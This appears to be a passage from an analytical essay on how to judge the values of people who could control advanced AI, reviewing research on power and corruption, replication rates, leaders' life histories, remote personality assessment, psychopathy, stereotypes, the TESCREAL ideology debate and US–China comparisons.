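A second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose taking points from followers. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. Partway through, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers and later the fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking points, 81% of those who gained power took points at least once after their power began to grow, compared with 53% of the others over the same rounds. Since about half of the leaders whose power didn't grow still broke their own rule, the experiment gives one more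 reason to be wary of stated values.

Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire took less at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them as their power grew. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone, though that result comes from one sample.

Part of the change that Bendahan and colleagues call corruption has a milder explanation. In the second experiment, when a leader with one follower took 50 points, the follower was left with 10 instead of 70. When there were three followers, each still had 50. A leader who would hate to ruin one person but doesn't mind inconveniencing three would take points more often in the second case without having changed. The fourth option also offered a bigger prize. The experiments establish that people take more when there is more to take and when the loss is spread over more victims. Someone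 who controlled advanced AI would have vastly more to take and vastly more people to spread the loss over.

### Whether power affects everyone alike

Two other teams found that power made some people behave better. In *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power* (2001), Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh sorted students by whether they usually respond to other people's needs or keep track of favors. In one experiment, a student sat in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair, then divided chores with another student. In the professor's chair, students who responded to needs took on more work, while those who kept track of favors left more to the other person.

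In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues asked about 100 students to write about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool that would run out if everyone took too much. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who wrote about having power, students who saw being moral as central to who they were took about 5.5, and the others took about 7.5.

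If these results are right, a leader's values before gaining power are worth studying closely, because power would amplify them. Bendahan's honesty result is evidence against this, but it doesn't strictly contradict the other results, because honesty is a different trait and Bendahan's leaders controlled real money instead of sitting in a chair or remembering being in charge.

### Which results have been repeated

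Experiments that only make people feel powerful have replicated poorly. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a large project called Many Labs 3 failed to reproduce the claim that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Bendahan and colleagues had cited this claim among their reasons for expecting power to corrupt. FORRT's *Power Posing*, which covers experiments on standing in an expansive "power pose", lists two failed replications and one mixed one. In one of the failures, the pose made people feel less powerful.

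The evidence that power's effect depends on the person is also thin. FORRT's *Culture and concepts of power* records a failed replication of a study linking people's cultural values to how they think about power. Another replication tested whether power over others and power over one's own life affect stereotyping differently, and FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* rates it as mixed. The original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new data largely supported them.

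Neither replication repeated the experiments by Chen's or DeCelles's team, so it is still unclear whether those findings hold up. Findings of this kind often fail to replicate. Showing that power affects one type of person more than another takes roughly four times as many participants as showing an average effect of the same size, and 100 students would be a small sample even for showing an average effect.

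*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 published claims, of which 151 (55%) held up. As a general guide, then, a striking result that nobody has repeated has about even odds of holding up. The main effect of power in Bendahan's work is probably more likely to hold up because it appeared in both experiments, although the same team ran both with similar students. The large meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues covers social class, and nobody seems to have done a meta-analysis of experiments that give people real power over others' pay.

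The evidence on wealth is firmer, with 471 studies suggesting that rich people are not generally meaner than others. A narrower claim, that the rich are less generous where inequality is high, failed a replication in 2024 (FORRT's *High economic inequality leads higher-income individuals to be less generous*).

### From a few dollars to a company or a state

Choices in these games predict some behavior outside them. Yale students who favored efficiency were more likely to take private-sector jobs, and those who favored equality were more likely to work for nonprofits. *Distributional preferences and political behavior* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2017) found that, in a broad sample of Americans, players who favored equality were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012.

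A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, had objected that a student who plays for the largest total against other Yale students may still want the government to redistribute wealth. The Obama result is a partial answer, but only for the average voter. The Yale students overwhelmingly preferred both efficiency in the game and the Democratic Party, so the game would have been a poor guide to how any one of them voted.

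These preferences can also shift. Yale randomly assigns new law students to their first-term instructors. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (*Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, 2009) found that students whose instructors stressed traditional economic ideas cared more about efficiency than those whose instructors drew on the humanities. Preuss and colleagues cite evidence that such preferences are usually stable over time. But if one term with a particular instructor can change them, years of running a company or a country might change them more.

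The options people have matter even more. In a 2007 study, John List found that far fewer people gave anything once the rules also let them take money from the other player. Many who had looked generous were apparently choosing the most decent option available. Someone who controls advanced AI could take as well as give, so a standard dictator game probably makes people look kinder than they would be in that position.

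Bendahan and colleagues can say that power caused the change because they assigned it at random. But random assignment also creates a further difference between their leaders, who had done nothing to get power, and the heads of AI laboratories, who competed for it.

Suppose that 70% of the leaders who would share control of advanced AI give away at least half the money in a dictator game, and that 50% of those who would not share control do the same. Learning that a leader gave at least half would then raise the estimated probability that they would share control from 50% to only 58%. These percentages are invented, but a larger effect would be surprising when the money is trivial to the leader and they know researchers are watching.

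Games about money also don't measure the desire to be the one who decides, which may be what a powerful person wants most. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tested for this desire in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Participants could keep a decision or hand it to a partner, and they typically wanted more for giving it up than the decision was worth to them in money. Founders with voting control could play the same game for stakes large enough to matter to them, and outsiders would learn more from how much the founders demanded than from whether they shared €100.

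## Life histories and personality assessment from a distance

Founders with voting control seldom volunteer for experiments, but every leader has a life history, and most have left many hours of recorded speech. Political scientists have long used both to explain what heads of state do. Their evidence covers thousands of people who held real power, including many whom almost no one could overrule.

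### Military service and the use of force

For their book *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis collected the life histories of more than 2,500 leaders. They used each history to score how prone the leader was to take risks, as Cambridge University Press' *What motivates leaders to go to war* (2016) explains. Of the childhood experiences they examined, such as poverty or divorced parents, only exposure to war seemed to matter much.

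Military service mattered more. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, counted how often leaders started militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. After adjusting for factors such as a country's power, they estimated the chance of starting a dispute in a given year at 12% for leaders who had never served, 13% for combat veterans, 17% for former rebels and 18% for leaders who had served without seeing combat. They propose that military life makes force seem like a normal way to solve problems, while combat also teaches people the harm it does. Rebels had already shown that they would take enormous risks.

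Going from 12% to 18% is a large relative increase, but the 2014 journal article of the same title reports smaller increases. Even with the larger figures, a prediction that a leader from the more dangerous group would start no dispute next year would be right 82% of the time. Background helps set a starting estimate, but most of the uncertainty about any one person remains.

The effect also depends on how free leaders are to act. In the most autocratic countries, service without combat was associated with a rise of about 15 percentage points in the yearly chance of starting a dispute, compared with about one point elsewhere. The book reports the same pattern for its risk score and attributes it to the weaker constraints on autocrats. If this is right, a controller whom nobody could overrule would act more on personal inclination than today's executives do. But autocracies also select leaders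 differently, often through violence, so weak constraints may not explain the whole gap.

Studies of businesspeople in politics fit this pattern loosely. David Szakonyi found that Russian firms gained favors from the bureaucracy when their owners won office. Brian Beach and Daniel Jones found that electing businesspeople to Californian city councils had little effect on budgets or unemployment. The two studies measured different things, but a Californian councillor also has less opportunity to help a family firm. Matthew Fuhrmann found that NATO governments led by former businesspeople spent less on defense. He argued that these leaders were more self-interested and so more willing to let allies pay, though they might also just dislike spending money.

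None of the chief executives of the leading American laboratories has served in a military, so the best predictor in Horowitz and Stam's data doesn't distinguish between them. Xi worked in uniform as a secretary to a senior defense official from 1979 to 1982 and would probably count as having served without combat. Trump would count as not having served. Their service records are slight evidence about how readily each would threaten another country, and almost none about how he would use AI on his own citizens.

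### How countries choose their leaders

A country that expects trouble may pick a veteran to lead it. Veterans would then start more disputes even if their service had no effect on them, because they would more often hold office in dangerous times.

Horowitz and Stam studied roughly 100 leaders who succeeded someone who had died of natural causes, because the timing of such successions doesn't depend on whether a war is likely. Those who had served in the military without seeing combat were still more likely to start disputes. The same was true in countries that had been free of disputes for five years. In those countries, though, combat veterans were also more dispute-prone than leaders who had never served, unless they had fought on the winning side of a war. The evidence that military service matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for a difference between soldiers who saw combat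 and those who didn't.

People also choose their own experiences. An aggressive young man may join the army because he is aggressive, in which case the army didn't make him so. Researchers can rule this out only when chance decides who has the experience. Ebonya Washington studied members of Congress who had daughters, since parents with a given number of children don't choose how many are girls. Members with more daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights, so life experience can change what a politician does.

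Whether an experience changed a leader or only attracted a certain kind of person often doesn't matter for a forecast, but it matters a lot when the way leaders are selected changes. Investors who want to win a race will fund founders who seem eager to race, and founders know this. A reputation for boldness acquired while raising money may therefore be better evidence of what investors wanted than of what the founder would do once investors no longer mattered.

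### Beliefs on record before taking office

Leaders in office may say things to justify decisions they have already made. Elizabeth Saunders (2009), in *Transformative Choices*, avoided this problem by using beliefs that two American presidents had expressed before taking office. She argued that some interventions try to rebuild another country's institutions, while others only try to repel an attack, because leaders disagree about where threats come from. Some think a country becomes dangerous, or vulnerable to a takeover, because of how it is governed, and others look mainly at its alliances and its behavior abroad.

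John F. Kennedy belonged to the first group. In a travel diary from 1951 he wrote that the communists in Vietnam were preaching independence and reform, and that the West would lose if it offered only the status quo. In 1954 he called the war there "an internal one". As president he put money and staff into counterinsurgency and development, and tried to change how South Vietnam was run. Lyndon Johnson, who had spent his years in Congress worrying about aggression directed from outside, concentrated on defeating the North.

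Comparing Kennedy with Johnson is useful because so much else stayed the same. Johnson was from the same party, kept many of Kennedy's advisers and took over because of an assassination, so voters had not asked for a new strategy. But the war was also going worse by then, and the comparison covers only two presidents, so it can't produce an effect size like Horowitz and Stam's. When Saunders read the early papers, she also already knew what both men went on to do, although she looked for their views on foreign aid and other countries' governments as well as on intervention. She claims only that their different beliefs visibly affected their choices.

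Saunders's method suits AI leaders quite well. Altman's 2015 warning about machine intelligence and the OpenAI founders' emails about control were written before any of them ran a powerful AI company. These records are better evidence of what the founders believed then than anything they have written since. But Saunders studied beliefs about causes, and two people who agree about what is dangerous may still want very different things.

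### Scoring a leader's words

A historian who reads a diary must decide which passages matter. Researchers who assess personality from a distance try to reduce that discretion by applying fixed rules to everything a leader says.

Margaret Hermann's Leadership Trait Analysis scores seven traits: belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, self-confidence, conceptual complexity, distrust of others, bias toward one's own group, and whether the leader focuses on tasks or on relationships. The analyst first collects at least 50 interview answers, preferably unscripted ones on several subjects from different years. Each trait has its own counting rule. For conceptual complexity, the analyst counts words that suggest nuance, such as "possibly" and "trend", and words that suggest certainty, such as "absolutely". The score is the share of these words that suggest nuance. The analyst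 then compares the leader with a reference group of other leaders, because a raw score alone doesn't show whether a trait is high or low.

Operational code analysis measures beliefs about conflict and control. Nathan Leites developed the idea around 1950 to explain the Soviet leadership, and Alexander George later reduced it to ten questions, such as whether politics is basically harmonious and how much a leader can shape events. In 1998 Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young published a way to answer these questions by scoring verbs. The coder notes whether the speaker's own side or someone else is acting, and whether the action is cooperative (supporting, promising, rewarding) or hostile (opposing, threatening, punishing).

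Suppose a chief executive told an interviewer: "We promised to share our safety tests. Our rivals opposed the idea, and one of them threatened to sue. Regulators support us. We will oppose a ban."

Other people do three things in this passage. One is cooperative (support) and two are hostile (opposed, threatened). The rule for how friendly the speaker thinks the world is:

view of others = share of their actions that are cooperative − share that are hostile

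This gives 1/3 − 2/3, or about −0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1. Applying the same rule to the executive's own two actions, a promise and an opposition, gives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. To measure belief in control, the coder divides the number of the executive's own actions by the total of five, which gives 2/5, or 0.4. The executive therefore seems to see a somewhat hostile world in which other people decide most of what happens, though a real analysis would use thousands of words.

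The example also shows how the method can go wrong. If a rival really threatened to sue, an executive who reported the threat accurately would score as more suspicious than one who left it out. If a publicist changed "We will oppose a ban" to "We will support a better law", the score for the executive's own approach would rise from 0 to 1 with no change in policy.

### How much to trust the scores

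Reliable scoring is easier to achieve than valid scoring. Hermann required new coders to reach an agreement of 0.90 with her own scoring before they could work on a leader, and software now gives the same text the same score every time. But coders can agree perfectly on which words to count as signs of distrust even if those words have nothing to do with it.

One way to check a profile's validity is to ask people who know the leader. Hermann compared her profiles of 21 leaders with ratings by journalists and former officials who had dealt with them, and found an average correlation of 0.84. This agreement is impressive, although the raters had presumably also heard the leaders' public remarks.

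A harder test is whether the scores predict decisions. Stephen Dyson scored Tony Blair's answers to foreign policy questions in the British parliament. Blair scored higher than other leaders on belief in his ability to control events and on need for power, and lower on conceptual complexity. Dyson linked these traits to Blair's decision to invade Iraq, though Blair has maintained that he acted in good faith on the intelligence he had. Dyson published his analysis in 2006, three years after the invasion, and it is much easier to find a trait that fits a known decision than to forecast one. Jonathan Keller did better by comparing many leaders' responses to international crises. Among democratic leaders, those whose scores suggested that they resist constraints responded more violently. Even so, few researchers in this field have published forecasts and then checked them.

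Scripts make the scores harder to interpret. Schafer and Scott Crichlow found that some of Bill Clinton's scores differed between prepared speeches and unscripted remarks. Jonathan Renshon compared Kennedy's public and private words and concluded that public statements can be a fair guide to private beliefs. He also found that George W. Bush's view of the world became more hostile after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so a major event can make a profile outdated. AI executives provide plenty of material because they give podcast interviews that last for hours, but they have answered the same few questions about safety and power so often that many of their unscripted answers are probably rehearsed.

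Language models could replace word counts because they can distinguish a report of a threat from a belief that everyone is threatening. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had two OpenAI models infer personality from Facebook posts. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own questionnaire answers. With that correlation, a model would correctly pick the more outgoing of two strangers about 59% of the time. Newer models may do better.

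With famous people, a model may repeat their reputation instead of analyzing their words. Xubo Cao and Michal Kosinski (2024) used only GPT-3's numerical representations of 226 public figures' names to predict how the public rated each person's personality, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.88. A researcher who asks a model to score Musk's speeches should therefore remove his name and anything else that identifies him, which is difficult when the topic itself, such as rockets, points to him. Finke and Casper also found that several models were biased toward their own makers, which is another reason not to let a company's model assess its chief executive.

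No published profile of an AI laboratory's leader seems to deal with these problems. The closest work is a 2017 study in which Martin Obschonka and colleagues used software to infer the personalities of about 100 famous entrepreneurs and managers from their tweets. Publicists may have written some of those tweets, as with the tweets that Brockmann and colleagues analyzed.

### Are powerful people often psychopaths?

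Psychopathy is a combination of callousness, manipulation, lack of remorse and poor impulse control. Newspapers often report that it is several times as common among chief executives as among other people, and sometimes that one in five chief executives is a psychopath.

The studies behind these stories are small, and most of their participants are not chief executives. Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare (2010) assessed 203 managers and executives whom seven companies had picked for development programs. Eight of them (3.9%) reached the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with around 1% of the general population. With only eight cases, the true figure for such people could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Those with higher scores came across as creative and good at communicating, but their companies rated them worse as managers and team players. The figure of one in five comes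 from a survey of 261 professionals in supply chain management. Belinda Board and Katarina Fritzon (2005) compared 39 senior British managers with patients at a high-security hospital. The managers were at least as narcissistic as the patients, but less aggressive and less irresponsible.

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) found in a meta-analysis of 92 samples that people with more psychopathic tendencies were very slightly more likely to become leaders (a correlation of 0.07) and very slightly less effective once they did (−0.04). An observer who guessed that the more psychopathic of two people was more likely to become a leader would be right about 52% of the time.

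A weak correlation can still matter at the extremes. If this one held all the way up to the most powerful one in a million people, and both traits followed a bell curve, the most psychopathic 1% of the population would make up about 2.4% of that group. But few of the samples included anyone nearly that powerful, so nobody knows whether the correlation gets stronger, weakens or reverses near the top.

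Which psychopathic traits a leader has probably matters too. Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) used experts' personality ratings of 42 American presidents. Presidents rated higher in boldness, which includes calm under pressure and social confidence, tended to perform better in office. Those rated more impulsive and antisocial did not, and they tended to have more misconduct, such as tolerating unethical behavior by subordinates. The experts knew how each presidency had turned out, which may have affected their ratings of boldness. Still, an observer who sees an AI executive's calm and charm as signs of psychopathy may be reacting to harmless traits.

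### Rare leaders who could do most of the harm

Even if the average leader is ordinary, a few exceptions may account for most of the danger. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue this in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They define malevolent people as those who score very high on psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a cold willingness to manipulate others), with Hitler, Stalin and Mao as their main examples. They argue that ruthlessness helps people take power, particularly in unstable countries and dictatorships, and that advanced technology could let such a leader do far more damage and make it permanent.

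The arithmetic supports them if the differences in harm are large enough. Suppose that 98 of 100 possible controllers would each do 1 unit of harm, and the other two would each do 1,000. Those two would account for 95% of the expected harm, so a study that found the typical controller to be decent would miss most of it.

The historical examples are less convincing than the arithmetic. Biographers infer Stalin's sadism largely from the atrocities he ordered, so explaining the atrocities by his sadism is circular. Fanatical beliefs can also lead people with fairly ordinary personalities to do terrible things, so a catastrophe may not require malevolence, and malevolence may be hard to separate from other causes.

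Finding such people in advance would be harder still. A test that caught 90% of malevolent leaders and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would be far better than anything available. But if 10 of 1,000 leaders were malevolent, it would flag 9 of them along with 99 harmless people, so a flagged leader would have only about an 8% chance of being malevolent. Manipulative people would also be good at passing the test, so Althaus and Baumann call for research on tests that people can't fake.

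An 8% chance is far too low to justify calling someone malevolent, but it would be a frightening risk to take with a controller of advanced AI who can't be removed. The argument therefore seems to support limiting every leader's power more than trying to identify the bad ones, because limits such as a board's power to dismiss its chief executive don't depend on knowing whether he is a psychopath.

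### Diagnosing people one has not met

In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said no, and some added diagnoses such as paranoia. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule, which makes it unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion on a public figure's mental health unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak.

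The rule protects people from accusations that they can't disprove. It also protects patients, who might avoid treatment if psychiatrists used diagnoses as insults. Lilienfeld and two other psychologists, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam, argued in 2018 that an interview isn't essential. People, especially psychopaths, can lie in interviews, and years of public behavior and accounts from people who know someone well can be more accurate. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can learn anything about personality from a distance, but it is a less persuasive reason to publish diagnoses, because the people who talk to journalists about a famous executive are often the executive's rivals.

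Claims about conduct are different because others can check them. If someone writes, "He told the board that a safety review had taken place when it had not," the minutes could show whether that is true. Almost no evidence could disprove "He is a narcissist," because any modesty he shows can be read as manipulation. Testifying about conduct takes no medical training, and psychiatrists can do it as well as anyone else.

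A diagnosis would add little to an estimate of a leader's values in any case. If an observer concludes from an executive's broken promises that the executive is a psychopath, and then lowers the estimate again because psychopaths break promises, the observer has counted the same promises twice.

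## Stereotypes, ideology and base rates

Few people with an opinion about Xi's or Zuckerberg's values have read much of what either man has said, and almost nobody has seen their private messages. People tend to fill such gaps with a stereotype of the person's group. Common ones include the greedy billionaire, the technology libertarian, the utopian who would gladly see machines replace humanity, the hawkish general, and the Chinese official who only carries out the party's orders. A flattering one is the safety-minded founder who reluctantly builds a dangerous technology for everyone's benefit.

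Surveys contradict some of these stereotypes. Most technology founders who answered the 2017 survey wanted higher taxes on millionaires. The stereotype of the hawkish general is at best half right, since American officers were less willing than many civilian leaders to start humanitarian wars but wanted fewer limits once a war had begun. Nobody has surveyed safety-minded founders as a group, so the belief that they are benevolent is no better supported than the belief that billionaires are greedy.

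### Mistaking what is distinctive for what is common

In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to each of four groups that people associate with that party. On average, respondents thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when 2% did. They thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when 6% were, and that 39% belonged to a labor union, when about 10% did.

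Ahler and Sood calculate that people overestimated these shares by 342% on average. More than half of that comes from the question about rich Republicans, because 38% is such a large multiple of 2%. The average error was about 20 percentage points, and it was only 7 points for evangelical Republicans and 5 for Southern Republicans. Errors of this size still give people a badly distorted picture of both parties.

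Stereotypes probably mislead people because a trait comes to mind when it is much more common inside a group than outside it, and people then assume that most members have it. Suppose 4% of AI executives wanted machines to replace humanity, compared with 1% of everyone else. The wish would be four times as common among executives (a likelihood ratio of 4), yet 96% of them would not share it. Similarly, most managers are not psychopaths, even if psychopathy is several times as common among managers as among other people.

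People made larger errors about the other party than about their own. Those who followed the news most closely had the most distorted picture of seven of the eight groups. Ahler and Sood caution that this is only a correlation, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand AI executives by reading more stories about them, since journalists write about the executives who do something remarkable.

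The respondents apparently believed their answers. In a separate experiment, Ahler and Sood paid some participants extra for each answer within five points of the truth, and the errors stayed the same. Telling others how common each group was in the whole population didn't improve their answers either. But people who were given the true shares for the other party saw its supporters as less extreme. An observer of AI leaders can similarly look for a survey before relying on an impression.

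### When stereotypes are accurate

Lee Jussim, Jarret Crawford and Rachel Rubinstein reviewed more than 50 studies in 2015 and concluded that stereotypes about demographic groups, such as men and women, often match measured differences quite well. Political stereotypes tended to get the direction of group differences right but exaggerate their size, as Ahler and Sood's respondents did.

Beliefs about national character were less accurate. In 2005 Antonio Terracciano and colleagues asked people in 49 cultures what their typical compatriot was like, and found almost no relationship between the answers and ratings of actual people's personalities. The personality ratings are hard to compare across countries, because someone who calls a neighbor punctual is comparing him with other locals. But if people can't describe their own nation reliably, they probably can't describe a foreign one either.

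Stereotypes are probably more accurate when people meet many members of a group and can check their impressions. Hardly anyone meets the head of an AI laboratory or a member of China's Politburo, so stereotypes about them probably resemble political stereotypes, which are partly right about the direction of differences between groups but greatly exaggerate their size.

### Love on one's own side, hatred on the other

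Motives are harder to check than incomes. For *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), Waytz, Young and Ginges asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the two parties engaged in political conflict. People rating their own party scored love of its own side as a motive at 4.5 on average and hatred of the other side at 3.6. People rating the opposing party gave nearly the reverse, 3.5 for love and 4.6 for hatred. The accompanying *Supporting Information* (2014) reports that Democrats and Republicans showed this pattern equally.

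Israelis and Palestinians also attributed more love to their own side and more hatred to the other, although Palestinians rated their own side's hatred almost as high as its love. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) found the same asymmetry in two samples of American partisans totaling 1,276 people. Those who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives but no better of their own party's. Feeling threatened may be a cause of this lower opinion or a result of it.

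These judgments may be easier to change than beliefs about who belongs to a party. When Waytz and colleagues offered some participants money for accuracy about the opposing party, their average rating of its hatred fell from 5.3 to 4.4 and their rating of its love rose from 3.9 to 4.7. Payment had no effect in Ahler and Sood's experiment. Perhaps people know, when they stop to think, that their opponents have decent motives too. But nobody has a true measure of a party's hatred, so participants may have just guessed that a more generous answer would earn them the money.

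A hostile reading can also be correct, since one side in a conflict may really be more hateful than the other. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency, not an error. Weisel and Böhm's *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* found, in experiments with soccer fans and supporters of political parties, that hatred could be an important motive, depending partly on how strong the enmity was and whether the conflict was about morality.

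*Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* explains that we often can't tell from an act alone whether it was meant to help one side or hurt the other, because it does both. For example, an American may see Washington's limits on chip exports as protecting Americans and Beijing's proposed limits on AI exports as hostility, while someone in Beijing sees the reverse. Both governments could be protecting their own people, trying to weaken the other country, or both.

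A simple check is to swap the names. Someone who thinks Musk needs his 85% of the votes at SpaceX to protect its mission can ask what they would think if Altman had 85% of the votes at OpenAI. Someone who trusts Anthropic's founders with their special share can imagine Zuckerberg holding the same share. There may be good reasons to answer differently, but they should be facts about the people involved, such as a promise one of them kept against their own interests.

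### Does an ideology explain the AI leaders?

In 2024 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a more elaborate group image. They argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from a family of ideologies that they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance by living indefinitely
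- extropianism and cosmism, two similar visions of settling space and creating new kinds of minds
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create superhuman intelligence
- rationalism, here a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning
- effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible using evidence
- longtermism, which gives great weight to effects on the distant future

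*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the theory as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. According to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, the moral framework behind that goal has its roots in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, and many of the eugenicists' prejudices remain. Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, puts Altman and Musk in several of the categories.

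Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, argues that people who promote AI and those who fear that it will end humanity share these origins. Torres describes a hoped-for future in which "trillions and trillions of people" live among the stars, with superintelligent AI as the most direct way there. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, explains that Torres considers these ideas so dangerous because very rich and influential people have embraced them. The worry makes sense, because a controller who cared mainly about trillions of future people might accept terrible losses among those alive today.

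In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that the label points to assumptions that outsiders may miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects the technology to kill everyone. Andreessen thinks people will die if AI that could have saved them is delayed. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

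But people can share premises without sharing goals, and Brennan complains that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space. Globaia, a website with simplified definitions from the paper, includes a similar caution and says that the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the race, which is easier to defend than a claim about what Altman or Musk personally wants.

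If the label fits both Yudkowsky, who would stop AI, and Andreessen, who would speed it up, its likelihood ratio for whether a leader would slow down is close to 1. It might be more informative about whether a leader would give computer minds the same rights as people, but asking the leader directly would be better. Amodei has said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if AI would decide better. That doesn't sound like someone eager to replace humanity, although it is only a stated value.

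Torres's case relies heavily on thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify letting many people die. Brennan replies that moral philosophers debate repugnant cases all the time and rarely act on their conclusions, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone in these movements acting on these particular conclusions. This is a good reply for now, but Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions. Few of them have had the power to sacrifice millions of people for the distant future, but a controller of advanced AI might have it.

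The argument from eugenics is weaker. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and introduced the idea of correlation, which medical researchers use every day without sharing his views. Evidence that the prejudices persist among AI leaders has to come from what those leaders say and do.

Financial motives could also explain much of what the theory attributes to ideology. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI adopted the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. An executive who promises investors superhuman AI may believe none of the seven doctrines. But some executives clearly do take such ideas seriously. Altman, for example, was writing about superhuman AI before he was selling AI.

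People also misuse the same labels to judge someone favorably. Many people trusted the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, an early investor in Anthropic, partly because he was an effective altruist. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, though he denied intending to defraud anyone. Brennan notes that one criminal doesn't discredit a whole movement. By the same reasoning, we can't assume that a particular member is trustworthy because the movement has good intentions.

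### Would AI under China's government be worse?

Andreessen has said that the greatest risk of AI is that China might achieve global dominance instead of the West. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him in an account of how technology leaders promoted the idea of a race with China. Companies that want less regulation have an interest in spreading this fear, but the fear could still be justified.

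In 2025 Tomás B., a citizen of neither China nor the United States, posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on the forum LessWrong (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG the US government). The most convincing answers concerned institutions. American voters can change their government every four years, courts and newspapers can expose abuses, and employees have resigned from AI companies in protest. Commenters knew of much less public discussion in China about the dangers of superintelligence, though one pointed to a 2024 report showing that some Chinese experts do discuss these dangers.

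Other commenters doubted that these protections would hold. One thought the Trump administration was deliberately eroding the limits on its power, and another expected either government to take over private laboratories as they neared superintelligence. They also disagreed about which government would share the wealth. One trusted China more because inequality in the US has grown for decades, while another pointed out that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism".

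Several arguments compared unlike things. One commenter praised ordinary Americans for giving to charity and creating Wikipedia, then described the Chinese government's mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Another objected that this compared the American people with China's leaders. A fair comparison would match leaders with leaders and citizens with citizens. The detentions, which China's government describes as vocational training to prevent terrorism, are relevant to how Xi might treat people he sees as a threat, but not to the values of an engineer at DeepSeek.

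The thread also contains flattering views of AI leaders. One commenter thought some heads of American labs had "pretty awesome politics", citing Altman's support for a universal basic income and Amodei's hopes of curing disease, but acknowledged that this might be posturing. Another trusted Google's founders partly because they grew up in the US, although most of the American politicians this commenter distrusts did too.

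One commenter argued that people differ more within countries than between them, so it was chance that the company championing open AI models was Chinese. Another replied that individual differences average out in large groups, so a hundred random Americans writing rules for an AI would probably value self-determination more, and political unity less, than a hundred random Chinese people.

Nationality can be a weak predictor of one person's values but a strong predictor of a large group's average. Suppose support for self-determination has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 20 points within both the US and China, and the American average is 10 points higher. A random American would then score higher than a random Chinese person only about 64% of the time. But the average of 100 random Americans would almost always be higher than that of 100 random Chinese people,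 because most of the individual differences cancel out.

A third commenter pointed out that governments and companies don't choose their members at random. A hundred Google employees wouldn't answer like a hundred ordinary Americans, and Politburo members are even less typical of China. If a single person ends up in control, individual differences don't average out, so nationality is weak evidence about that person's values. It may still be strong evidence about which courts, elections or party rivals could stop them.

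A commenter cited Christian Welzel's 2011 analysis of public surveys in 87 countries, which found that the gap between Asian and Western support for personal freedom and democracy disappears after adjusting for education and access to knowledge. This is good evidence against the idea that Asian cultures are inherently authoritarian. But the adjustment only explains the gap. The actual averages still differ, and neither describes the people in power.

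The stereotype that Chinese officials simply do what the party wants has a similar weakness. Even if they all obeyed perfectly, an observer would still need to know what the few people who direct the party want. Obedience isn't unique to China either, as Hegseth showed when he declined to say what he would do if Trump gave an unconstitutional order. One participant in the thread argued that the Chinese party has factions and ideological disputes, which outsiders miss when they treat it as a simple dictatorship.

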